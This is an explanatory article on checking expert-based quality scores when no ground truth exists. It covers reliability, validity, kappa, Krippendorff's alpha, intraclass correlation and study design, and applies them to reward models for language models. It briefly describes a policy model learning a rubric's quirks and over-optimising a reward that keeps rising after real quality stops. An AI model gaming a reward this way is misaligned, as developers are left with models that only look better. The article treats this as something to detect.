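# How to validate expert-based quality metrics when there is no ground truth

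## What an expert rating is supposed to measure, and how it can fail

An expert-derived metric is a numerical quality score built from expert ratings. The simplest is the average of several experts' marks. Experts can also write a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each, which other people or a language model then apply. Developers can also train a model on past ratings so that it can score new work without an expert. People use such metrics when they have no ground truth, meaning no independent record of the quality the ratings are meant to measure. For example, reviewers score grant applications, physicians score medical advice, and teachers score essays.

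AI developers also use these scores to train models. In the usual procedure, which Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) describe in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, people compare pairs of outputs, developers use those preferences to train a reward model that scores outputs, and another model, called the policy, learns to produce outputs that score well. A bad rating in an ordinary evaluation misleads its readers, but when the rating is built into a reward model, training repeatedly rewards the policy for the same error. A rising score during training doesn't show that the policy has improved. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite search queries, points out that the rubric's own score is bound to rise even if the policy has merely learned the rubric's quirks.

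The running example is a fictional foundation that receives 120 research proposals and has twelve experts to score them. Each proposal goes to six experts, chosen at random, so each expert reads 60 proposals and scores every one from 1 to 10. The foundation has money for 30 projects. It also wants to train a reward model on the scores, so that a language model can learn to write better proposals. Before using the scores to choose projects or train the model, the foundation needs to know whether they reflect the quality of the proposals.

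### Why the ground truth is missing

For some qualities, there will never be an outcome to check a rating against. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, from Unofficial Google Data Science, gives the examples of how funny a joke was and how beautiful a song is. The foundation has the same problem if it asks its experts how elegant a proposal's argument is.

In other cases the outcome can be observed, but only long after the rating. An experiment may take three years, and citations to it may take another five to accumulate. Jafari and colleagues, who had psychiatrists rate AI replies to messages about mental health, note that the consequences of such advice unfold over months and years.

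Selection causes a different problem, which waiting does not solve. The foundation will see results only from the 30 projects it funds, not from the other 90. Because those 30 are the ones its experts rated highly, it won't find out if they underrated a brilliant proposal. Similarly, a bank learns which borrowers default but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The foundation could find out only by funding some proposals with low scores, and the bank only by lending to some applicants with low scores.

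### Predictive and constitutive claims

An expert's score of 8 can be either a predictive or a constitutive claim. A predictive claim might be that a proposal will work if funded. Its truth depends on what happens, so six experts who all believe it can all be wrong. A claim is constitutive when expert judgement is part of what makes it true. For example, good prose is roughly what competent critics judge to be good when they read it attentively, with no further fact about the prose that they could have missed.

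Evidence for a predictive claim has to come from outcomes, or from something already known to correlate with them. For a constitutive claim, agreement among competent judges counts directly as evidence, but it can still be unclear who is competent and whether they judged under good conditions. Critics can be tired, or impressed by a famous name on the title page. A constitutive rating is therefore wrong when it differs from what competent judges would conclude with enough time and attention, and without seeing the author's name. Researchers can test a rating by checking whether a second panel reaches the same verdict under those conditions.

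A current example is the neutrality metric in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), which marks AI answers about the news as neutral or not. The researchers work with Forum AI, a company that turns expert standards into automated judges of AI answers, and senior experts wrote the standards for neutrality. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere. They leave open whether another equally qualified panel would have produced materially different labels, which is the most important question for a constitutive metric.

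Many rubrics mix predictions with judgments about whether something meets a standard, without separating the two. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated 360 replies on eight factors. One factor was the likelihood of harm, which is a prediction, and another was whether the reply kept proper boundaries and included proper disclaimers. On the second, one psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while another required only that the reply not pose as therapy and that it suggest professional help. Following up with patients would not fully settle this disagreement, because it is partly about what an AI ought to do. Averaging the two marks gives a score that corresponds to neither standard. The foundation would benefit from asking its experts separately whether a project will work and whether the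 proposal is well reasoned.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that would recur if someone repeated the rating. Validity is how closely ratings track the quality they are meant to measure. Unofficial Google Data Science explains the difference with a bathroom scale. A scale that shows the same weight every time is reliable, even if it reads five pounds too high. Someone who used it to measure their height would get repeatable readings of the wrong thing. Those readings might look sensible, because taller people tend to weigh more.

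Unreliable ratings cannot be very valid, because scores that jump about at random cannot follow anything closely. The reverse does not hold.

The word "variation" in the definition matters too, because an expert who gives every proposal a 6 is consistent but provides no information about which proposals are better. One of the psychiatrists came close to this, giving 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 on boundaries. *RAR^2* (2026), a method for training on rubric scores, therefore calls for judgements that are both stable and able to distinguish one response from another.

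### The parts of a single rating

The ways in which a rating can go wrong are easier to keep apart in a formula:

rating = true quality + shared error + rater leniency + rater-by-item preference + occasion noise

Suppose one expert gives proposal 17 a score of 7. The foundation sees only that score, which might be the sum of a true quality of 5.0, a shared error of +1.5, a leniency of −0.5, a preference of +1.2 and occasion noise of −0.2.

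True quality is what the score is meant to measure, on the same 1-to-10 scale. If the score is meant as a prediction, true quality is how well the project would turn out.

Shared error is a mistake or preference that the experts have in common. Suppose Proposal 17 uses a fashionable method, and all twelve experts trained when everyone admired that method. Each expert adds about a point and a half to its score without noticing.

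Rater leniency is an expert's general tendency to mark high or low. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book of that name, gives the example of a tough judge and a lenient one who pass different average sentences on the same ten defendants. Among the psychiatrists, the most generous averaged 4.19 on a five-point scale and the strictest 3.64. On boundaries alone, the gap was 1.69 points. At the foundation, a proposal can lose its grant because it happened to be assigned to strict readers.

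Rater-by-item preference is how much more one expert likes a particular proposal than the expert's general leniency and the proposal's general standing would suggest. For example, an expert who loves fieldwork rates field studies higher. This preference is error if the claim is predictive, but it may be a legitimate difference of view if the claim is constitutive. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) build a model that separates real differences in how raters read a task from lapses of attention and from the effect of forcing raters to tick one answer when two seem reasonable. In their experiment on toxic comments, the usual method of checking automated judges against a single "correct" label picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method picked.

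Occasion noise is the variation in an expert's scores for the same proposal on different occasions, such as on a Tuesday morning and on a Friday after scoring forty others. It reduces accuracy more than one might expect. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality-test profiles, fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements, and used the models to diagnose new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were fitted to. They used no information that the clinicians lacked, so their advantage came from consistency.

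Each term varies from rating to rating, and the variances of the terms are called variance components. Suppose that for the foundation the variance is 1.6 between proposals, 0.6 for leniency, 1.0 for rater-by-item preference and 0.8 for occasion noise. If these parts are independent, the total variance is 4.0, and the reliability of a single rating is 1.6 / 4.0 = 0.40. Averaging six experts divides the last three components by six, so their sum falls from 2.4 to 0.4. The reliability of the average is 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.80, which most people would find respectable.

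### Why agreement cannot reveal shared error

The 1.6 between proposals combines true quality and shared error, because both belong to the proposal and affect every expert's score in the same way. If the true quality of proposal 17 were one point higher and its shared error one point lower, every rating of it would be the same. So would anything computed from the ratings, such as an agreement coefficient, an average or a correlation between experts. Adding more experts from the same pool does not help separate them. As the number of experts grows, leniency, preference and occasion noise average away, leaving an increasingly precise measure of the sum of true quality and shared error.

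Two versions of the foundation show how much can hide there. In both, the experts produce the same pattern of ratings. (True quality and shared error are uncorrelated here, to keep the sums simple.)

| | Experts mostly right | Experts mostly misled |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true quality | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Variance of shared error | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Reliability of the six-expert average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
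| Correlation of the average with true quality | 0.71 | 0.32 |

Each correlation is the square root of the ratio of the variance of true quality to the variance of the average rating (2.0). With unlimited experts, reliability would reach 1.00 in both versions, but the correlations would rise only to 0.79 and 0.35.

An extract from the book *Noise*, which Maria Shriver published as *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrates this with shooting targets seen from behind. You can see how widely each team's shots are spread, but without the bull's-eye you can't tell which team shot closest to it. Common statistical models of ratings, including the one that Unofficial Google Data Science describes, call the part of a rating that belongs to the item its "true score". That score corresponds to the middle of the cluster of holes, and it is only an assumption that the bull's-eye is there.

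### When experts have had a chance to learn

When the ratings alone cannot show whether experts are right, we can ask whether the experts were in a position to develop good judgement. Psychologists largely agree on what this requires. Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Klein, who studied the often excellent hunches of fire commanders and nurses, expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In their account, skilled intuition is recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory. This works only if the environment contains regular cues and the expert has learned them through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. For example, a burning building gives early signs of collapse, which a commander who has seen many fires can pick up. Individual share prices and political events decades away offer nothing comparable to learn from.

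In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) asked why some researchers kept finding brilliant experts while others kept finding poor ones, and concluded that they had studied different tasks. In his theory, competence requires knowledge, suitable psychological traits, cognitive skills, good decision strategies and a task with the right characteristics. Earlier work had neglected the task. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of his review, livestock judges, astronomers, chess masters and accountants did well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear in both groups because they are good at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule.

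The foundation's experts have probably had quick, clear feedback on whether a statistical design holds up, since colleagues and referees point out such faults. But feedback on whether a three-year project will succeed is slow and arrives only for funded work. It can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands in between, he infected them and made his predictions come true. Similarly, a high score could make a reviewer look accurate by bringing a proposal money, staff and attention that help it succeed.

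These conditions can make validity more or less plausible, but they don't test it, because they describe the experts' history and field rather than the 720 particular scores the foundation needs to know about. They are also open to interpretation. Goldfarb and colleagues cite Kahneman and Klein in support of expert evaluation and suggest that intelligence analysis and legal reasoning arguably contain tasks that meet the conditions, although Shanteau lists intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers. Fractionated expertise could mean that both are right about different tasks, but then someone has to check the task at hand.

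Experts can feel sure of ratings that have little validity, so asking how confident they are can't replace validating the ratings. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he could tell who would succeed. He still felt that way after results from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity.

### The tests and the failures they look for

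Each of the following tests checks for one way the scores can fail, and how many tests a user needs depends on what the scores are for.

- Agreement between experts who work independently shows how much of a score comes from leniency and personal preference, and so from who happened to read the proposal.
- Repeat ratings, in which an expert scores the same proposal again some weeks later, expose occasion noise.
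- Statistical estimates of accuracy, computed from the ratings alone, look for individual experts who guess or who are much less accurate than the rest.
- Planted errors, known defects that someone puts into a proposal on purpose, catch experts who all miss a fault that ought to lower the score.
- Comparison with novices exposes scores that rest on length, polish or other features that anyone could see.
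- Delayed outcomes catch the experts who agreed with one another about projects that then failed.
- A comparison of the reward model with fresh expert ratings shows whether the model has learned the experts' judgement or some shortcut that resembles it.
- Checks during training look for over-optimisation, in which the reward goes on rising after real quality has stopped.

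## Planning one study that can run all the tests

The foundation could only evaluate scores it had already collected. A team that starts earlier can plan its ratings so that every test is possible. Suppose a laboratory wants to reward a language model for writing good research proposals. Six experts and six novices score 120 proposals on a scale from 1 to 10. The experts score 30 of them again after four weeks, 40 are paired with a copy that has a known error added, and 30 later become real projects.

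A single expert rating has a total variance of 4.0, as it did at the foundation, but the parts differ a little:

| Variance component | Variance |
|---|---|
| Item (true quality plus shared error) | 1.6 |
| Rater leniency | 0.4 |
| Rater-by-item preference | 1.2 |
| Occasion noise | 0.8 |

Reliability is again 0.40 for one rating and 0.80 for the average of six experts' ratings. A real team would have to estimate these figures from a pilot.

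### Decisions before the first rating

The laboratory first states in one sentence that the score should express how useful the results would be to other researchers if a competent team carried out the project as written. A score defined this way is a prediction, so the results of real projects can show that it is wrong. The words "as written" matter because a good team can get useful results from a bad idea by changing the plan.

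Without a sentence stating the research question precisely, nobody can tell whether the design fits it. Mokkink, Boers and colleagues (2020), in *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies*, surveyed 52 specialists to reach agreement on standards for reliability studies. When they tried draft standards on three published studies, they found the research questions too vague to judge the designs against. Mokkink and colleagues also ask which part of the procedure a study repeats. If the laboratory's experts gave their second score from old notes, the study would miss any variation between their readings.

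The right measure of reliability also depends on how the score will be used. A reward has to rank proposals correctly, and an expert who marks everything a point low doesn't change the ranking. If the laboratory instead funded every proposal above 7, a strict panel would cost applicants money. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* (Mondal, Candel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliability for consistency, which ignores differences in leniency between experts, from reliability for agreement, which counts them as error. For a single rating here, reliability is 1.6 / 3.6 = 0.44 for consistency and 0.40 for agreement.

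Experts could also compare proposals in pairs. This removes the effect of leniency, since a strict expert is strict with both, but it doesn't show whether either proposal is good, and 120 proposals make 7,140 pairs. It also takes many judgements to separate two closely matched options. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the planning rule n ≈ 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%. A chatbot that wins 56% of its comparisons in a pilot would need about 731 judgements. That number depends on the pilot's win rate, though, and with the 50 comparisons in the paper's example, the 56% is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

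The laboratory chooses scores, which it can turn into pairs later if the training method needs them. A 10-point scale is enough. Visscher and Yengo (2023) calculate in *The effect of the scale of grant scoring on ranking accuracy* that scores on a 10-point scale correlate 0.987 with scores on a continuous one, and scores on a 5-point scale 0.958. Adding assessors improves a ranking more than adding points to the scale.

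The team also has to decide who counts as an expert. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors it studied, including experience and expertise, had small effects on agreement. Experience could still affect who is right. The laboratory requires its experts to have led at least two similar projects to completion, because such people have seen plans fail. It sets this rule before seeing any scores so that it can't later exclude experts whose scores it dislikes.

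Finally, the team writes down which results would make it abandon the metric. If the experts score damaged proposals no lower than clean ones, the team will not use the scores as a reward, however closely the experts agree. It sets numerical limits for the other tests at the same time, because a team that sets limits after seeing its results can always choose ones they meet. Goldfarb and colleagues had set a target of 0.67 for agreement between their experts. When agreement on the political lean of AI answers was 0.65, they called the results promising and kept refining the protocol. Because they had stated the target, readers can see that the result missed it.

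### Choosing and arranging the proposals

Reliability depends on how much the items differ, so a study that uses only good proposals can make sound experts look unreliable. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) analysed ratings of 72 applications from the American Institute of Biological Sciences and 2,076 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Over the full range of applications, the reliability of a single rating was 0.37 for the first set and 0.34 for the NIH set. When the analysis included less than about the top 70% of applications, the standard estimates of reliability fell to zero.

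They ranked the applications by the same ratings they then used to estimate reliability, which exaggerates the fall in reliability. But the laboratory would still see a large fall if it kept only the better half of its proposals. If quality follows a bell curve, the item variance would drop from 1.6 to 0.58 and the reliability of one rating from 0.40 to 0.20, even with the experts judging exactly as well as before. The laboratory therefore collects funded proposals, rejected ones and rough first drafts, and adds some written by a language model, because the reward model will have to score those.

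Every expert reads every proposal, because if the strict experts happened to get the weak proposals, it would be hard to tell strictness from weakness. The blind repeats separate an expert's lasting preference from momentary noise. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* explains that a single rating of each proposal by each expert cannot distinguish the two. Without repeats, the laboratory would see only their sum, 2.0, and could not split it into 1.2 and 0.8.

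The split affects how the laboratory should spend its money. It could get six readings of a proposal from six experts reading once or from three experts reading twice. A second reading by the same expert reduces only the occasion noise, so three experts reading twice would give a reliability of 1.6 / (1.6 + 1.6/3 + 0.8/6) = 0.71, compared with 0.80 for six experts reading once.

Each damaged twin is a copy of a proposal in the set because comparing matched pairs removes most of the noise. When the same expert scores both versions, that expert's leniency and preferences largely cancel out. If the damage lowers every proposal's score by the same amount, we can estimate that drop to within about ±0.16 points with 40 pairs and six experts. Comparing 40 damaged proposals with 40 unrelated clean ones would give about ±0.61 points.

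Experts must not notice which documents are copies, so each works in two sessions four weeks apart:

- In the first session an expert reads 90 documents: one copy from each of the 40 pairs and 50 other proposals.
- In the second session the expert reads 100 documents: the other copy from each pair, 30 repeats and 30 proposals that are new to the expert.

For each pair, half the experts see the clean copy first and half see the damaged copy first. Each expert also gets the documents in a different random order, so that tiredness doesn't always affect judgments of the same proposals.

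*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024) combined several of these elements. In it, 605 reviewers scored two short mock reviews, one describing a proposal with no weaknesses and one describing a proposal with randomly assigned weaknesses. Two weeks later, 186 of the reviewers were invited to score the same texts again, and 83 finished, just above the target of 80. But each version with weaknesses had only 26 to 30 repeat scores. The laboratory can tolerate fewer dropouts, since losing one expert before the second session would remove a sixth of its repeat scores, so it holds back part of the fee until the end.

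### Keeping the experts and the test items apart

Experts who discuss proposals before scoring them will agree more, but this can make the scores less reproducible. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers into four panels, which scored applications from the same pool of 25. They measured agreement with an index on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level:

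| | Within panels | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| All panel members after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

In one panel, three reviewers had each settled on a 4, on a scale where 1 is best. The chair said their concerns were pretty serious for that score, and all three moved to a 5. The evidence on differences between panels is thin, because only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel. Even so, anyone who looked at a single panel after its meeting would have overestimated its reliability. The laboratory therefore collects and locks all scores before its experts talk to one another.

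A team can also inflate agreement by tuning its rubric on the test items. When their experts disagree too much, Goldfarb and colleagues study the disagreements and rewrite the standards. This is a good way to improve a rubric, but the items that guided the rewriting can no longer fairly test agreement, so they measured it again on held-out items. Agreement barely changed for the type of source an AI answer cites (0.82 and 0.83), but it fell from 0.79 to 0.72 for neutrality and from 0.93 to 0.69 for whether a source is state-controlled. Few sources in the held-out set were state-controlled, so chance may explain part of the last drop. The laboratory therefore drafts its instructions on practice proposals from outside the 120.

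The reward model needs a stricter separation between training and test data. The laboratory picks 30 of the 120 proposals at random and withholds them, together with any damaged twins. It also withholds every score from two of the six experts. The people who build the reward model get only the other four experts' scores on the other 90 proposals. The model then has to predict the two withheld experts' scores on the withheld proposals. If the laboratory withheld only the proposals, a model that had copied the quirks of the four experts would pass. The drawback of testing against only two experts is more noise, because their average score has a reliability of only 1.6 / 2.8 = 0.57.

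### What each part costs

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, ran the closest real counterpart to this study. They took ideas that researchers and a language model had produced for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), an earlier study that had already proposed carrying them out, and had 43 researchers do so. Each researcher worked for about 103 hours, at $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, so a project cost about $2,660 before computing. Reviewers of the finished projects took about 52 minutes per review and received $50. At those rates the laboratory would pay roughly the following:

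| Part | Cost | What the laboratory loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Six experts score 120 proposals | $36,000 | Agreement between experts; statistical estimates of accuracy |
| Repeats of 30 proposals | $9,000 | Test-retest stability |
| 40 damaged twins | $12,000 | The planted-error test |
| Six novices score 120 proposals | $36,000 at most | The comparison with novices |
| 30 projects, with four reviews each | $86,000 plus computing | The check against delayed outcomes |
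| Sealed proposals and experts | Half the expert ratings, which the reward model can't train on | A fair test of the reward model |

The total is about $179,000, excluding any fresh expert ratings during training. The laboratory should also expect dropouts. In the study by Si and colleagues, 23 of the 66 people who started did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. At that rate, the laboratory would need to recruit about 46 people to complete 30 projects.

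Reading time is a problem too. At 52 minutes each, 190 documents would take an expert about 165 hours, whereas the reviewers in the NIH panels had six applications each. If the laboratory limited proposals to two pages that experts could read in 15 minutes, the total would fall to about 48 hours.

*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, fixes its rating budget before it freezes the set of items, and lists in order what to cut if the work proves too much. The laboratory can do the same. It would do better to cut the number of novices first, rather than the projects. The projects take almost half the money, but only they can show whether highly scored proposals work.

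### How many proposals and how many experts

The laboratory chooses a sample size that keeps the confidence interval, the range of values the data leave plausible, acceptably narrow. *Accessible 2D video-based system for gait kinematic analysis*, a study of how to measure people's walking, illustrates the usual procedure. With four raters and an expected reliability of 0.80, the researchers needed 71 participants to estimate reliability to within ±0.08. They raised this to 84 to allow for losses.

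One of the formulas that Mondal and colleagues review gives these 95% intervals for the laboratory's single-rating reliability of 0.40:

| Design | Ratings | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 240 proposals, 3 experts | 720 | 0.31 to 0.52 |
| 120 proposals, 6 experts | 720 | 0.32 to 0.51 |
| 60 proposals, 12 experts | 720 | 0.31 to 0.52 |
| 240 proposals, 6 experts | 1,440 | 0.33 to 0.48 |

For a total of 720 ratings, the planned design is slightly better than the alternatives. Doubling the number of proposals would help only moderately. Even unlimited proposals would leave an interval of about 0.35 to 0.45, because six people give only a rough estimate of how much experts in general differ in leniency.

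When there is no convenient formula for a result's interval, the laboratory can resample. It draws 120 proposals at random from its 120, allowing repeats, recalculates the result, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. This shows how much the result would vary with other proposals but the same experts. To include variation between experts, it must also resample the experts.

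For the average score across all proposals, resampling only proposals would give a margin of error of about ±0.25 points, but the true margin is about ±0.56 once you allow for a different panel. Goldfarb and colleagues had two experts per task and resampled only items, so their intervals reflect only the choice of items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

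Resampling six experts is crude, since a typical draw contains only about four different people. The laboratory must also leave out comparisons between an expert and their own duplicate, which would otherwise count as perfect agreement.

Treating every rating as independent evidence causes a similar error. When Si and colleagues treated their 181 reviews as independent, projects based on human ideas scored significantly higher than those based on AI ideas on four of five measures, but none of the differences was significant when they counted each of the 43 projects once. They reported that they lacked the statistical power to confirm this preregistered hypothesis.

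The weakest part of the laboratory's plan is its sample of 30 projects. In the foundation's two cases, the correlation is 0.71 if the experts are mostly right and 0.32 if they are mostly misled. With 30 projects, the confidence intervals around these correlations would be about 0.47 to 0.85 and −0.05 to 0.61, even if outcomes were measured perfectly. The intervals overlap, so a result around 0.55 would fit either case. A hundred projects would separate the two cases and cost about $286,000.

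## Measuring how far experts agree

When the six experts have finished, the laboratory has 720 first scores for its undamaged proposals. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of comparisons in which two experts gave the same score. But this percentage is hard to interpret, because people who scored at random would sometimes match too. Researchers usually report one of three coefficients instead: Cohen's kappa for categories such as pass and fail, Krippendorff's alpha for almost any kind of rating, or the intraclass correlation for numerical scores.

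### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two of the experts also mark every proposal as a pass or a fail. Kappa compares their agreement with the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of proposals on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own pass rate but chose which proposals to pass at random. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

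The same raw agreement can give very different kappas, depending on how many proposals pass:

| | Each expert passes half | Each expert passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass it | 54 | 102 |
| Only one passes it | 12 | 12 |
| Both fail it | 54 | 6 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

If both experts passed 90% of proposals at random, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. The experts actually agreed on 90%, which is 8 points above chance out of a possible 18.

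Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give a more extreme case from real data. Two examiners checked dogs' eyes to decide whether the dogs should breed. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of the 53 shared verdicts were "yes". When the researchers altered the data so that the shared verdicts were 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77, although agreement was still 88%.

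The low kappa reflects a real weakness, which is that the experts agree much less on the rarer verdict. An adjusted kappa, 2p_o − 1, ignores how common each verdict is and would be 0.80 in both columns of the table. Kowalska and colleagues also calculate agreement separately for each verdict. They double the number of cases where both examiners gave that verdict, then divide by the total number of times the two examiners gave it. For the left eyes, this agreement was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no". In the right-hand column of the table, it is 94% for passes and 50% for fails. A laboratory that wants to screen out bad proposals should care most about the 50%, which can't be seen from the raw agreement of 90%.

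Kappa can rise even when the experts' disagreements become systematic. If all 12 disagreements in the right-hand column went the same way, with one expert always stricter, kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.46. Kappas from two studies are comparable only if the categories are equally common in both (Stemler, 2004, *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*). The usual labels, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60, therefore mean little unless the reader also knows the pass rate.

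### Krippendorff's alpha

On a 10-point scale, ordinary kappa gives the same penalty to scores of 7 and 8 as to scores of 2 and 9. Weighted kappa penalises each disagreement according to its size, but it handles only two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even when some have skipped items. The foundation would need this because only six of its twelve experts read each proposal.

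The formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two scores for the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between two scores drawn from the whole data set. For numerical scores, disagreement means the squared difference. At the laboratory, two experts' scores for the same proposal differ because of leniency, preference and occasion noise, so their average squared difference is 2 × (0.4 + 1.2 + 0.8) = 4.8. For two scores drawn from the whole data set, it is about 2 × 4.0 = 8.0. Alpha is therefore about 1 − 4.8/8.0 = 0.40, the same as the reliability of a single rating.

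Users of Krippendorff's alpha have to decide what counts as a disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example with four observers, 12 items and some missing values. Alpha is 0.74 if the values from 1 to 5 are only category names, 0.82 if they are ranks and 0.85 if they are numbers. It rises because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring values, which count as smaller disagreements once the values have an order. If a paper reports alpha without naming the version, readers can't tell which one it used.

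By convention, social scientists rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. Single experts' scores at the laboratory have an alpha well below both cut-offs, but the laboratory doesn't plan to use them on their own.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the variance between items divided by the total variance, so it is reliability as defined at the start. Researchers estimate it by splitting the variation in the scores into mean squares, which measure how far averages spread. If the laboratory's scores matched its planned variances exactly, it would find:

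- a mean square of 11.6 between proposals
- a mean square of 50.0 between experts
- a residual mean square of 2.0, which contains rater-by-item preference and occasion noise.

The mean square between proposals contains the residual plus six times the item variance, because six experts score each proposal. The item variance is therefore (11.6 − 2.0) / 6 = 1.6. The mean square between experts contains the residual plus 120 times the leniency variance, so the leniency variance is (50.0 − 2.0) / 120 = 0.4.

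The laboratory can now calculate four versions of the ICC:

| | One expert | Average of six experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (leniency counts as error) | 1.6 / 4.0 = 0.40 | 1.6 / (1.6 + 2.4/6) = 0.80 |
| Consistency (leniency ignored) | 1.6 / 3.6 = 0.44 | 1.6 / (1.6 + 2.0/6) = 0.83 |

A report could give either 0.83 or 0.40 as "the ICC" for the same scores, depending on whether the writer wanted the laboratory to look good or bad. The names of the statistics add to the confusion. Cronbach's alpha is the version in the bottom right-hand corner and is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* warns that Cronbach's alpha ignores absolute differences between raters. A good report gives both the single-rater and the averaged figure, as *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* does for three evaluators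 who scored 132 chatbot answers to dental questions.

*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both agreement and consistency instead of choosing one in advance. If the two are nearly equal, the raters are about equally strict. If consistency is clearly higher, some raters mark systematically higher than others, and an F-test can check whether the difference is due to chance. For the laboratory's experts, the test statistic is 50.0 / 2.0 = 25, and equally strict experts would rarely produce a value above about 2.2. The experts therefore differ in leniency, but correcting for this would raise a single expert's reliability only from 0.40 to 0.44, because personal preferences and occasion noise lower it much more.

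### What averaging can do

The reliability of an average follows from the reliability ρ of one rating by the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average of k ratings = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.40, the average rating of two experts has a reliability of 0.57, rising to 0.67 with three experts, 0.80 with six and 0.89 with twelve. Each further expert adds less than the one before. Applying the formula to both ends of the interval around the laboratory's single-rater figure, 0.32 to 0.51, gives an interval of 0.74 to 0.86 for the average of six.

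The laboratory's 0.40 would be high for peer review. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 reviews of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and found a single-reviewer ICC of 0.26. The fund used an average of 2.82 reviewers per proposal, so by the formula its average ratings had a reliability of about 0.50. It would have needed twelve reviewers per proposal to reach 0.80.

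Journal referees agree only a little more. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 reliability coefficients from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean ICC was 0.34, with a 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.40, and the mean kappa was 0.17. At an ICC of 0.34, a journal would need eight referees to reach a reliability of 0.80.

The true figure may be lower still. Studies with more manuscripts reported less agreement, as did studies that described their rating scale, and Bornmann and colleagues conclude that reports of high agreement are less credible than reports of low agreement. One likely reason is that small studies are easier to publish when their results look good. An average that gives large studies more weight is 0.23. However, nine of the coefficients were ordinary correlations between two reviewers, and the analysis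 squared these to put them on the same scale as the ICCs. Squaring them probably lowered the average a little, because the correlation already equals the ICC when reviewers are equally strict and use the same range of scores.

Peer review still has some value. Twelve or even eight reviewers per paper would be expensive, but a laboratory that needs only 120 reliable scores can afford to average the scores of several experts. Collecting several ratings per example is harder to afford for a reward model's training data, which has tens of thousands of examples with one rating each.

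### The ceiling on validity

Reliability limits how closely a score can track true quality. An average score consists of an item part, which belongs to the proposal, and noise, which is unrelated to the proposal's quality. It follows that

correlation of score with true quality = √reliability × correlation of item part with true quality

The last term cannot exceed 1, so the correlation with true quality is at most the square root of the reliability. For the laboratory, that maximum is √0.83 = 0.91. The consistency figure is the right one here because differences in leniency between experts don't change the ranking when every expert reads every proposal.

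The laboratory reaches this ceiling only if its experts have no shared error. If 0.6 of the item variance of 1.6 is shared error, the item part correlates only √(1.0/1.6) = 0.79 with true quality. The score then correlates 0.91 × 0.79 = 0.72. The table gives both figures for different numbers of experts:

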